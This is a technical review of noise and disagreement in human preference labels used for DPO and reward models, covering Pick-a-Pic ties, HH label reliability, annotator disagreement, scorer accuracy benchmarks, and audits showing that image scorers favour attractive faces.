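*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 511,840 pairs with a winner and 71,907 ties in the first version of Pick-a-Pic, so users declined to choose 12% of the time. Removing ties from the second version cuts it by about 11%, from about 959,000 pairs to 851,293. Diffusion-DPO studies usually drop the ties, although PickScore's training used them.

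Dropping ties makes weak preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose 100 users compare two similar kinds of picture, and 35 prefer the first, 25 prefer the second and 40 declare a tie. Without the ties, the first kind gets 58% of the votes, and DPO's target for the scaled margin is 0.34. If each tie counted as half a vote for each side, the share would be 55% and the target 0.20. Ties are also the only direct evidence in the data that a user found a pair close, because each pair has one judge and the application did not record how strongly people felt.

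Users evidently called many ties between pictures that differed on automatic measures of attractiveness or fit to the prompt. In the same paper, the researchers kept only ties in which both pictures had nearly the same Aesthetic Score, which rates attractiveness, and nearly the same CLIP Score and VQAScore, which both rate fit to the prompt. Only 8,537 of the 71,907 ties passed, though this number depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. Some users may have felt that a strength in one picture made up for a different strength in the other.

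### Pick-a-Pic labels checked against scorers

Among the pairs with a winner, nearly half of the winning images have a lower Aesthetic Score than the image they beat. About 40% have a lower CLIP Score, and about 40% have a lower VQAScore. Over 70% score lower on the Aesthetic Score, the CLIP Score or both. The researchers take this as evidence that winners often excel in one respect and fall short in another.

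The result may reflect real trade-offs, or it may mean that the Aesthetic Score captures little of what these users cared about. A measure unrelated to users' choices would score the winner below the loser half the time, and the Aesthetic Score comes close to that. If two independent measures scored the winner lower in 50% and 40% of pairs, at least one of them would do so in 70% of pairs (1 − 0.5 × 0.6), which is about what the paper found.

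The same doubt applies to the five scorers that Liu and colleagues used in Semi-DPO: PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward, the CLIP Score and the Aesthetic Score. Only 21% of the human labels matched all five scorers, but on the first version of the dataset, the CLIP Score and the Aesthetic Score alone supported fewer than 30%, so these two could account for most of the missing agreement. PickScore was trained on an earlier version of the same dataset, so its agreement with the labels is not independent evidence that they are right.

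When a fairly good scorer contradicts a label, that is only weak evidence that the label is wrong. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and that a scorer identifies the right winner 70% of the time, whether or not the label is correct. In 100 pairs it will contradict 27 correct labels and 7 wrong ones, so only about one in five contradicted labels is a mistake. Contradiction by all five scorers would be much stronger evidence. If their errors were independent, all five would contradict a correct label about once in 400 cases and a wrong label about once in 6, so roughly 88% of the labels they all contradicted would be wrong. The calculation doesn't hold if the scorers share a bias. For example, all five might score the ice cream cone higher than the glowing skyline, although the user had asked for a river.

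### Anthropic's HH dataset and a committee of reward models

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) measured how often a committee of reward models unanimously disagreed with human preference labels for text. The labels came from Anthropic's HH dataset, in which crowd workers chose between two chatbot responses, for helpfulness in one part and for harmlessness in the other. The committee was made up of eight of the best reward models on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The table shows how many of them agreed with the human label.

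| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.78% | 8.02% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.23% | 30.94% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.59% | 38.74% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 42.40% | 22.29% | 37.07% |

The first two rows add up to 25.77%, which is why Yeh and colleagues say that over 25% of the dataset has low or no agreement with the committee. However, the committee isn't a neutral standard. They explain that models like those in the committee typically learn from datasets like UltraFeedback, whose labels come from language models. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because crowd workers and language models value different things, especially when judging harm.

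To find out what caused the conflicts, the researchers drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups and gave every pair to three new annotators, for 480 annotations in total. The annotators could also mark both responses as good or both as bad, and they explained their choices. They agreed with the original label more often when more reward models did, so the committee's votes do provide real information about label quality. In one pair where all eight models disagreed with the label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The response labelled as better suggests asking the dog, while the other suggests a bed and some toys.

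Yeh and colleagues then sorted the unreliable cases by cause. Among the pairs where all eight models and a majority of the new annotators opposed the label, they attributed 64% to plain mislabelling. They later write that 64% of human mistakes occur in this group, but this misreads their own table, where the percentages add up to 100 within each group. The 64% applies only to this group, not to the whole dataset. All eight models opposed 7.11% of the labels in HH, so even if the new annotators had rejected every one of those labels, plain mistakes in the group would make up about 4.6% of HH (64% of 7.11%). Other groups may contain further mistakes, and the 64% comes from at most 40 pairs.

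Mislabelling accounted for only 2% of the unreliable cases in which the three new annotators failed to agree. In 37% of these cases the annotators saw the same faults but disagreed about how serious they were, in 29% they used different criteria, and in 28% the question was a matter of taste, such as a request for travel tips. Where the annotators rejected both responses, the main causes were harmful advice in both (39%) and false or irrelevant content in both (36%). The original crowd workers had to choose one response even when neither was harmless, such as when both explained how to cheat in an exam.

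### Why annotators disagree

HH records only one choice per pair, so Yeh and colleagues needed a committee and new annotators. Datasets with several votes per pair show disagreement directly. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual votes from two such datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude cases with only ties and slight preferences. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better.

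Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so agreement is higher in the released data than in the full set of annotations.

The researchers read 100 of the disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of them then independently applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have more than one cause.

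| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answer against refusal | 5% | 4% |
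| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or mistaken output | 14% | 24% |

In one underspecified request, the user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the chatbot introduces itself as a server, and in the other it prints a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so two annotators can prefer different responses without either being wrong. Image prompts are often only a few words long and are at least as underspecified.

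The last row covers errors in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. The list has no entry for careless annotators, and a reader looking for a reason behind a choice can usually find one. The study therefore shows that taste or interpretation could plausibly explain most disagreements, but not how many annotators actually chose for those reasons.

Reward models trained on such votes tend to predict a clear winner even when annotators don't agree on one. On MultiPref, the Skywork reward model gave the response it scored higher an average winning probability of 84% when the annotators agreed on a winner and 76% when most of them called a tie.

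In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether the response pair, the question asked or the annotator causes disagreement. Thirty-three graduate students labelled 720 pairs from HH, with two students per pair. Each student rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the two, with "no preference" as an option.

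When choosing directly, the two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, compared with about 36% expected by chance given how often they used each answer. They made opposite choices on 19%, and on the remaining 22% one student had a preference and the other had none. Preferences worked out from the single ratings agreed about as well, with 54% identical and 14% opposite. The study found no evidence for the common belief that comparisons produce better data than ratings.

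The format did affect which pairs the two students disagreed on. Of the pairs they disagreed on most strongly in one format, only about a quarter also drew strong disagreement in the other. The same two students judged each pair both times, so this is evidence against explaining the disagreements simply by taste, since two people with firmly opposed tastes about a pair should have disagreed in both formats.

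Dsouza and Kovatchev also had eight language models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, label the response pairs. Each label went to whichever response was more predictable to the model. Most pairs of models agreed strongly, with a kappa above 0.8, but the models agreed only moderately with the students. Part of the high agreement comes from pairing models with their own instruction-tuned versions. The method also differs from usual practice, in which developers ask a model judge directly for its choice. Still, the result illustrates that agreement between labellers doesn't make their labels right. People can also agree for bad reasons, for example when most raters favour the picture with the more attractive face.

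### The claim that 20% to 40% of labels are wrong

Papers on noisy preferences often repeat that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong. The figure comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collected noise rates from earlier work. Only one row of its table covers human labels, with rates of 19% to 37%. The other rows cover AI judges and reward models, with rates from 15% to just over 41%. In those rows, a label counts as noise when the model disagrees with the human choice, so human labels are assumed to be correct there but error-prone in the human-label row.

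Gao and colleagues attribute the human row to crowd workers. Its source is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The 58 labellers for this test were mostly graduate students, and Zheng and colleagues call their votes expert votes. They compared labellers with one another and had no answer key, so a noise rate of 19% to 37% means only that labellers agreed on 63% to 81% of votes. The 81% is consistent with the human agreement of about 80% that Zheng and colleagues report. Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts, but this rate measures disagreement among the experts themselves.

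Disagreement between two people is also larger than the error rate of either. If each of them errs independently with probability $e$ on a choice between two options, they disagree with probability

$$2e(1-e)$$

A disagreement rate of 19% then corresponds to an error rate of about 11% per person, and 37% to about 25%. These estimates assume that every pair has a right answer and that all disagreement is error. If some of the disagreement reflects differences in taste, the error rates would be lower.

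Other published figures have similar origins. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among labellers at OpenAI, as signs of incorrect and ambiguous preferences. Im and Li mention concerns that HH contains "more than 25% of noise", citing Yeh and colleagues, who had measured how many reward models agreed with each label. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates noise in several public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained model rates as unlikely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5% to 20% as a rule of thumb for real annotation noise.

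The measured figures are all rates of disagreement, either between people or between people and models. None of them is safe to use as the flip rate in robust DPO, where setting that rate too high can leave the loss without a minimum.

### Error, taste or no preference at all

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from disagreement of this size. Gao and colleagues treat it as noise that lowers the quality of training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that most of it reflects "individual predilections" and that a model trained on majority labels learns to serve one point of view. In the Pick-a-Pic study, Zhang and colleagues accept that some minority labels are valid tastes, but their method gives less weight to both these labels and mistaken ones, because both pull the model away from the majority. This is defensible if the aim is a single model for a general audience, but it does not serve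 people with minority tastes, such as the seven who preferred the other picture of the girl.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question the assumption, shared by both sides, that the annotator had a preference to begin with. They draw on opinion survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly unrelated answers. Respondents without an opinion still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form a preference on the spot, and the wording or the order of the options can change it.

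Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human judgments about chatbots. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random answers would mostly have cancelled out in the averages, so the inconsistent annotators must have leaned in some direction. But removing them also changes the mix of opinions, which may explain some of the shift. The researchers concede that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better, so their argument applies most to value-laden questions and least to pairs like the Titanic example.

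Asking the same person about the same pair twice would help separate the explanations. Someone with a firm taste gives the same answer both times. Someone who has a preference but clicks wrongly 10% of the time repeats their answer 82% of the time, and someone with no preference who picks at random repeats it half the time. Pick-a-Pic was not built for this test, because the pair changes after each pick.

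The nearest substitute is to test whether a user's past choices predict their later ones. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for 631 Pick-a-Pic users in *Personalize at Test Time*. They trained a model to score each image on 50 dimensions derived from visual attributes such as art style, colour palette and mood. They then estimated how much weight each user gave to each dimension, and tested those weights on 50 held-out choices per user. Personal weights predicted about 77% of these choices, compared with about 69.5% for a single set of weights for all users.

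The 7.6-point gain from personal weights suggests that some users differ from the rest in a consistent way. If users departed from the common taste only by mistake, personal weights would have nothing extra to learn. The gain covers about a quarter of the choices that the shared weights got wrong. The rest could be mistakes, choices made without a real preference, or tastes that 50 dimensions fail to capture.

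Two features of the test may inflate the gain. Every user in it had made more than 60 choices, and such users may have firmer tastes than most. The same winning image can also appear in several of a user's pairs. If those pairs are split between the training and test sets, the personal weights can learn what the user wanted from one prompt, such as a river, which would raise the test score without reflecting a lasting taste.

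## Accuracy tests: how often automatic labellers match human choices

Testers usually check an automatic labeller on pairs of outputs that people have already judged. The labeller picks a winner for each pair without seeing the person's choice, and its accuracy is the share of pairs where the two choices match. For a developer labelling DPO data this way, the remaining share is the proportion of labels that would contradict the person who judged the pair.

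### The Pick-a-Pic test of 2023

Kirstain and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts, each written by a different user, and took one pair per prompt. They used 500 of these pairs for tuning and the other 500 as the test set. No training pair shares a prompt with either set, although some users may appear in both training and test data.

Users could declare a tie, so a labeller gets one point for giving the same answer as the user, half a point if only one of them answers "tie", and nothing if they name opposite winners. The team tuned the threshold for how close a prediction must be to count as a tie separately for each scorer.

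| Labeller | Accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test set |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% |
| Human experts | 68.0% |
| HPS | 66.7% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| CLIP-H | 60.8% |
| Aesthetic Score | 56.8% |
| Random | 56.8% |

The half points explain why the random baseline is above 50%. A labeller that tosses a coin and never answers "tie" would average 50%. One that always answers "tie" gets a full point for every real tie and half a point for every other pair. If 68 of the 500 pairs were ties, it would score 68 + 216 = 284 points, or exactly 56.8%. That 13.6% share of ties is also close to the 12% in the first version of the dataset. The Aesthetic Score's identical result suggests that its best threshold made it call every pair a tie too.

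DPO labels normally have no ties, so accuracy on the pairs where the user chose a winner is more useful. If PickScore had never answered "tie", it would have earned 34 points from the 68 ties and its other 318.5 points from the remaining 432 pairs, an accuracy of 74%. Its threshold for answering "tie" was tuned to raise the score, so it would probably do no better than 74% if it had to pick a winner every time. About a quarter of its labels would therefore contradict the user, even on data from the same application as its training data.

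### The claim of superhuman accuracy

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman because it beat the human experts by 2.5 points. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge this missing context and explain that "superhuman" means better than an annotator without it. PickScore lacked it too, but had learned from other choices by users of the same application.

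The test set is also too small to show whether PickScore is more accurate than the experts. With 500 pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about two points, so the 95% interval for PickScore runs from roughly 66.5% to 74.5% and includes the experts' score. The paper's much narrower range, 70.5 ± 0.142, covers only the variation between three training runs with different random seeds, not the variation from which 500 pairs were in the test. Chance could easily explain PickScore's lead over the experts, but not its lead of more than nine points over ImageReward.

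A safer reading is that PickScore and outsiders predict these users' choices about equally well. Paid crowd workers, like the experts, are outsiders because they did not write the prompts. If a developer wants to know what a prompt's author would have picked, hiring crowd workers may therefore be no more accurate than running PickScore.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

No labeller that gives one answer per pair can match every user when users disagree. Suppose that on every pair a share $p$ of people prefer the same picture, and that a labeller identifies this majority favourite with probability $m$. Its expected accuracy against one randomly chosen person is

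$$a = m\,p + (1-m)(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.8, a labeller that always finds the favourite scores 80%, and one that scores 74% finds it on 90% of pairs. If everyone agrees, a labeller that scores 74% is wrong about the favourite on 26% of pairs. Pick-a-Pic has only one vote per pair, so the test cannot distinguish these cases. Bai and colleagues' gain from personal weights suggests that differences between users account for at least part of PickScore's misses.

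Scorers have made little progress on this test since 2023. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports 72.8% for its scorer of the same name, built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. *HPSv3++* (2026) introduces a successor that scores 70.5%, the same as PickScore. These differences are within sampling error. The comparison also assumes that every scorer was graded by the same rule for ties, since PickScore's 70.5% could be as much as 74% if tied pairs are excluded.

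### Newer scorers and newer images

Results on other datasets vary much more. The table combines the accuracies that Ma and colleagues report with those of HPSv3++. ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic contain images from early diffusion models. HPDv2 covers a wider range of generators, and HPDv3 adds newer ones such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, along with high-quality photographs. MPS, a 2024 scorer, rates several aspects of an image separately.

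| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 60.8% | 57.1% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 61.6% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 63.8% | 65.7% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| MPS | 63.1% | 67.5% | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| HPSv3 | 72.8% | 66.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| HPSv3++ | 70.5% | 66.0% | – | 86.7% |

Two older automatic scorers match human choices less often on HPDv3 than on HPDv2. PickScore falls from 80% to 66%, and MPS falls by 19 points. More disagreement among annotators does not seem to explain the drop. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair, except those from the image service Midjourney, and report average agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 against 59.9% for HPDv2.

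The age of the scorers' training data only partly explains their errors. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP-based scorer on their own new data, it reached 63.5% on HPDv3, slightly below PickScore. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters reached 66.3%, and the 7-billion version reached 76.9%. Scoring newer images accurately apparently requires a stronger model as well as newer labels, so retraining a scorer of PickScore's design on recent votes may not help much.

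HPSv3++ gains nearly ten points on HPDv3 but nothing on the two older datasets. Its extra training includes groups of images made for the same prompt by generators of different strength, and one of its components estimates from an image how capable the generator was. Recognising the stronger generator is a good way to predict which image people chose when the two images come from different generators, but it doesn't help when both come from the same model, as they do in many DPO pipelines.

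Accuracy also depends heavily on how clear the difference between two images is. On MJ-Bench, which uses separate sets of pairs to test different aspects of an image, HPSv3++ is right on 98.7% of pairs that test image quality, but on only 69.8% of those that test which image fits the prompt better. A developer who labels only the best and worst of sixteen candidates can therefore expect fewer wrong labels than one who labels random pairs, provided the gap in scores reflects a difference people would see.

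The most informative data on close pairs from a recent generator come from the dataset behind HPSv3++. Qwen-Image generated six images per prompt, and annotators compared pairs of them separately for fidelity to the prompt and for aesthetic quality. On the test set, HPSv3 matches about 75% of the aesthetic labels and 73% of the fidelity labels, while HPSv3++ matches 79.1% and 88.1%.

These figures overstate the scorers' accuracy because the dataset was filtered first. The team discarded every pair on which HPSv3 and a model judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, both disagreed with the human. The aesthetic pairs fell from 164,000 to 117,000 and the fidelity pairs from 145,000 to 95,000. Counting the discarded pairs as errors gives an estimate of HPSv3's accuracy on the original labels. If the filter accounts for the whole reduction and the test pairs are typical, HPSv3 matched about 53% of the original aesthetic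 labels (0.75 × 117/164) and 48% of the fidelity labels, which is close to chance.

The filter in *HPSv3++* removes a human label when two models both contradict it. It removed 29% of the aesthetic labels and 34% of the fidelity labels, even though supervisors had already inspected the annotators' work. *HPSv3++* describes the filter as a conservative way to remove obvious errors, but two models choosing independently at random would both contradict the human on only 25% of pairs. Either the annotators made many mistakes, or the two models tend to agree with each other where people judge the images differently.

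Scorers can still be good at ranking whole generators. Ma and colleagues compared scorers' rankings of 11 generators with people's rankings and found a rank correlation of 0.81 for PickScore and 0.94 for HPSv3, where 1 is a perfect match. Each ranking averages over many images, so scattered errors mostly cancel out. A high correlation therefore does not imply that the labels on individual pairs are equally reliable.

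### Model judges

General vision-language models can match human choices less often than small scorers do. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B by showing it one image at a time, asking whether it was a good image of the prompt, and using the probability of "yes" as a score. The scores matched 56.6% of the human choices in the ImageReward test set, compared with 61.6% for PickScore. Qwen2.5-VL was trained on far more images and text than PickScore, but not on these kinds of preferences.

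Accuracy also depends on how a model is asked to judge images. UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to rate images in words, scored 60.0% in the same test. A version that reasons at length before answering scored 53.6%. Its developers had trained it to compare two images side by side, but Su and colleagues asked it to rate each image separately. Both models also give coarse ratings, which makes similar images hard to tell apart.

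Judges trained to explain their preferences do better. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter judge beat all open scorers that output a single number on three benchmarks of image generation and editing. It also beat Gemini-2.5-Flash and came close to GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, commercial models from 2025 that now have successors. However, *RubricRM* (2026) found pairs with mismatched images or wrong preference labels in GenAI-Bench, one of the three benchmarks, so a judge can lose points there for correct answers.

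Capable judges can also contradict one another. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes two versions of an image generator, one trained against PickScore alone and the other against the paper's own scorer alone. Two recent models compared each version with the original generator on 1,000 prompts. Gemini-3.5-Flash preferred the PickScore version to the original in 46% of comparisons and the other version in 51%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the order reversed, with 52% for the PickScore version and 42% for the other, so a developer's choice of scorer would have depended on the judge.

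### Similar accuracy, different judgments

A labeller with 75% accuracy may make errors on all kinds of pairs, or only on pairs where the worse picture is glossier. The second pattern does more harm in DPO, but telling the two apart requires checking which picture features affect the labeller's choices, as well as measuring its accuracy.

*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, AAAI 2026) compares human and model judgements of separate image attributes. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators. One rater per pair gave an overall preference on a five-step scale and also compared the images on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and the presence of requested objects. Several model judges answered the same questions, but scorers such as PickScore could give only an overall preference.

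The best scorer, PickScore, had an overall correlation of 0.50 with the human ratings, close to the 0.46 of the best judge, GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation was 0.41. Parthasarathy and colleagues describe this as good alignment, but the human raters agreed with each other more closely. When college students rated a subset of the pairs, their ratings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 with the researchers' ratings, depending on the attribute.

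The judges also combined the attributes differently from people. People's overall preference correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects. Claude's overall verdict correlated strongly with the presence of those objects, and style and artifacts mattered less to it than to people. GPT-4o's ratings of the attributes were barely correlated with one another, whereas people who saw faulty anatomy, for example, also tended to report artifacts. Aesthetics was important to people and to both judges.

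These correlations don't directly measure how much weight people or judges give each attribute. If both images in most pairs contained the requested objects, the presence of objects could seldom decide a human preference, however much people cared about it. But people and judges saw the same pairs, so the difference between their correlations still needs an explanation. A judge that gives more credit for objects than people do will produce different DPO labels when a complete but ugly image is paired with an attractive one that is missing a requested object.

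Parthasarathy and colleagues then tested the judges on single attributes, using images with known answers. For anatomy, they rendered 3D human bodies, half of them with joints bent in impossible ways. A human evaluator classified 78% correctly, GPT-4o and Claude 52%, and a smaller model trained specifically for the task 58%. The judges often misclassified energetic but normal poses, such as running or kicking a ball, as impossible. GPT-4o and Claude did better at telling whether one object was above, below or beside another, scoring 75% and 71%, against 99% for the human. All the commercial judges date from 2024, so current ones may have overcome these weaknesses.

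In a more controlled comparison, Su and colleagues trained two scorers from the same vision-language model on the ImageReward preferences. The second was also trained on about 37,000 examples in which one image came with a right and a wrong description, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". Both scorers matched 66.3% of human choices on the ImageReward test set, but the first picked the right description for an image 78.4% of the time and the second 85.3%.

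The difference became much larger when Su and colleagues used the scorers as rewards to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with reinforcement learning. They measured the results with GenEval, which tests whether images show the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Training with the first scorer lowered the generator's GenEval accuracy from about 46% to 39%, while training with the second raised it to 61.5%.

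Reinforcement learning uses the scorer repeatedly as the generator changes, so it probably magnifies the scorer's weaknesses more than labelling a fixed set of pairs for DPO does. When the two scorers only picked the best of several finished images, which is closer to how DPO pipelines choose winners, the second usually did only slightly better.

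## Controlled audits: which image features automatic scorers reward

Two scorers can agree with human choices equally often and still make different mistakes. Researchers can find these mistakes with controlled audits, in which they change one feature of an image, hold everything else fixed and measure how the score changes. For example, if PickScore gives a portrait 21.0 points and the same portrait with smoother skin 21.3, the smoother skin raised the score by 0.3.

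An audit needs no human labels, so differences in taste don't affect the result. But it needs edits that change only one feature, and no editing tool does this perfectly. Software that makes a face look younger may also sharpen the picture, and the sharpness may cause the higher score. Careful researchers therefore add control edits or repeat the test on real photographs.

### How a score bonus becomes a wrong label

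Suppose an image model returns two portraits for the same prompt. Portrait A is better, but portrait B has smooth skin, which adds 0.3 points to its score. If A's quality lead is worth 0.1 points, B scores 0.2 higher, and a script that picks the higher score records the wrong winner. If A's lead is worth 0.5 points, A still scores 0.2 higher and the label is correct. The bonus reverses a label only when the worse picture has the feature and the quality gap is smaller than the bonus.

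The bonus therefore reverses labels most often when the two pictures are close in quality. In a hypothetical set of pairs, only one picture in each pair has smooth skin, and smoothness is unrelated to quality. If the quality gaps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the bonus would reverse 12% of the labels. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it would reverse 34%. All these errors favour smooth skin, so a larger dataset doesn't cancel them out.

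Taking the best and worst of sixteen candidates avoids near-ties, but the scorer's bias still affects the training pairs. Suppose eight of the sixteen portraits have smooth skin, and quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The top-scoring portrait then has smooth skin about 64% of the time, and the bottom-scoring one lacks it about as often. Almost every label is correct, because the winner really is the better picture. But among the pairs DPO trains on that differ in skin smoothness, the smooth portrait wins about three times as often as it loses.

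### Attractive faces, from raters to scorers

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced one such bias, towards attractive faces, from people to scorers and then to generated images. They recruited 51 participants online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a public collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". All participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

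The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set. Neither could contain generation faults, so better rendering should not explain why one ranked above the other. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were asked to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger when they judged aesthetics (p = 0.028). Faces that looked more trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiarity made no significant difference.

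A simulated leaderboard gives a better idea of the size of the effect, which the p-values don't measure. The researchers converted the rankings into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap in points predicts how often one side beats the other. Generated faces with an average attractiveness of 67.9 finished 124 points ahead of real faces with an average of 34.1, enough to win about two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, with an average of 63.5 against 53.7, they finished 12 points ahead.

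These match-ups were chosen to show what could happen, so they don't measure the distortion in any existing leaderboard. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, the order of the questions. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and may have rated a face more attractive because they had just put it first.

The researchers took 100 CelebA-HQ portraits and used an image-editing model to vary 40 attributes one at a time, including age, hair colour, nose shape and attractiveness. They made four edits of random strength per attribute to each portrait, which gave 16,000 images. Every scorer that needed a prompt received "a photo of a face". The researchers then calculated how closely each score followed the strength of each edit.

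They later measured the same relationship on ordinary generated faces, using 10,000 images from each of five generators and a separate model to estimate attractiveness. The last column of the table gives the range across the generators.

| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness, edited portraits | Correlation with attractiveness, ordinary generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 0.10 to 0.29 |
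| PickScore | 0.64 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.35 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 0.07 to 0.31 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | – |

For the first four scorers, no attribute correlated more strongly with the score than attractiveness. ImageReward's score depended more on other features, such as narrow eyes, which lowered it. For CLIP and the Aesthetic Score, which the researchers included as controls, attractiveness was not among the five attributes most strongly correlated with the score. PickScore and HPSv2.1 started from CLIP, so the bias toward attractiveness probably entered when their developers trained them on human choices.

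The figure of 0.64 may not reflect attractiveness alone, because the edits overlap. PickScore's scores also correlated with youth (0.56), an oval face (0.55) and lipstick (0.51), and an edit towards "attractive" may change all of these at once. It may also produce a cleaner image. On real photographs, where editing faults can't play a role, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with human attractiveness ratings, so attractiveness would account for about 12% of the variation in scores. Mannering and colleagues did not rely on PickScore for this check because its training data contained only generated images.

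On ordinary generated faces, attractiveness accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in PickScore's scores. These faces also differ in pose, lighting, rendering and prompt, which all affect the score. The two images in a preference pair share a prompt, so neither column of the table gives the exact figure for DPO data, but the second column suggests that attractiveness decides the preference mainly when the two images would otherwise score similarly.

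An attractive face can occasionally outweigh visible faults in an automatic scorer's rating. In one illustration, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) generated an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. GPT-Image-2 (2026) then turned a blurred copy of that picture into an unattractive face without obvious faults. PickScore gave the first picture 20.52 and the second 20.03, so a labelling script would record the faulty picture as the winner.

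Whether such a label is wrong depends on what the developer wants the labels to measure. Pick-a-Pic told its users to click the image they "personally prefer". If those users prefer attractive faces, PickScore predicts their choices correctly by giving such faces higher scores. The label is clearly wrong if the developer wants a judgement of image quality, or if the prompt asks for a plain face.

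Mannering and colleagues tested the second case with ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts its starting noise step by step to raise a scorer's rating. PixArt-α's initial images matched the prompt, "a photo of an unattractive face", with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimisation against HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. HPSv2.1 gave the attractive faces higher scores even though its input included the prompt.

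Fine-tuning had a similar effect. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its HPSv2.1 score and a small generator of celebrity faces to raise its PickScore. Over three passes through the training data, predicted attractiveness rose for both models, and the faces became younger and more often female. Training with PickScore also turned many non-white faces white.

### Do annotation instructions explain the difference between scorers?

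ImageReward's lower correlation may come from how its developers collected labels. Its annotators described and rated each image, then ranked the images by fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. HPD's instructions mixed personal aesthetic appeal with image quality and fit to the prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) likewise attributes ImageReward's emphasis on matching the prompt to its annotation criteria.

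The experiment with 47 participants supports this explanation, since the fidelity instruction weakened the preference for attractive faces, though it did not eliminate it. ImageReward also differs from PickScore in its architecture, training images and annotators, any of which could matter. A fair test would train the same architecture twice on the same images, with labels collected under a different instruction each time.

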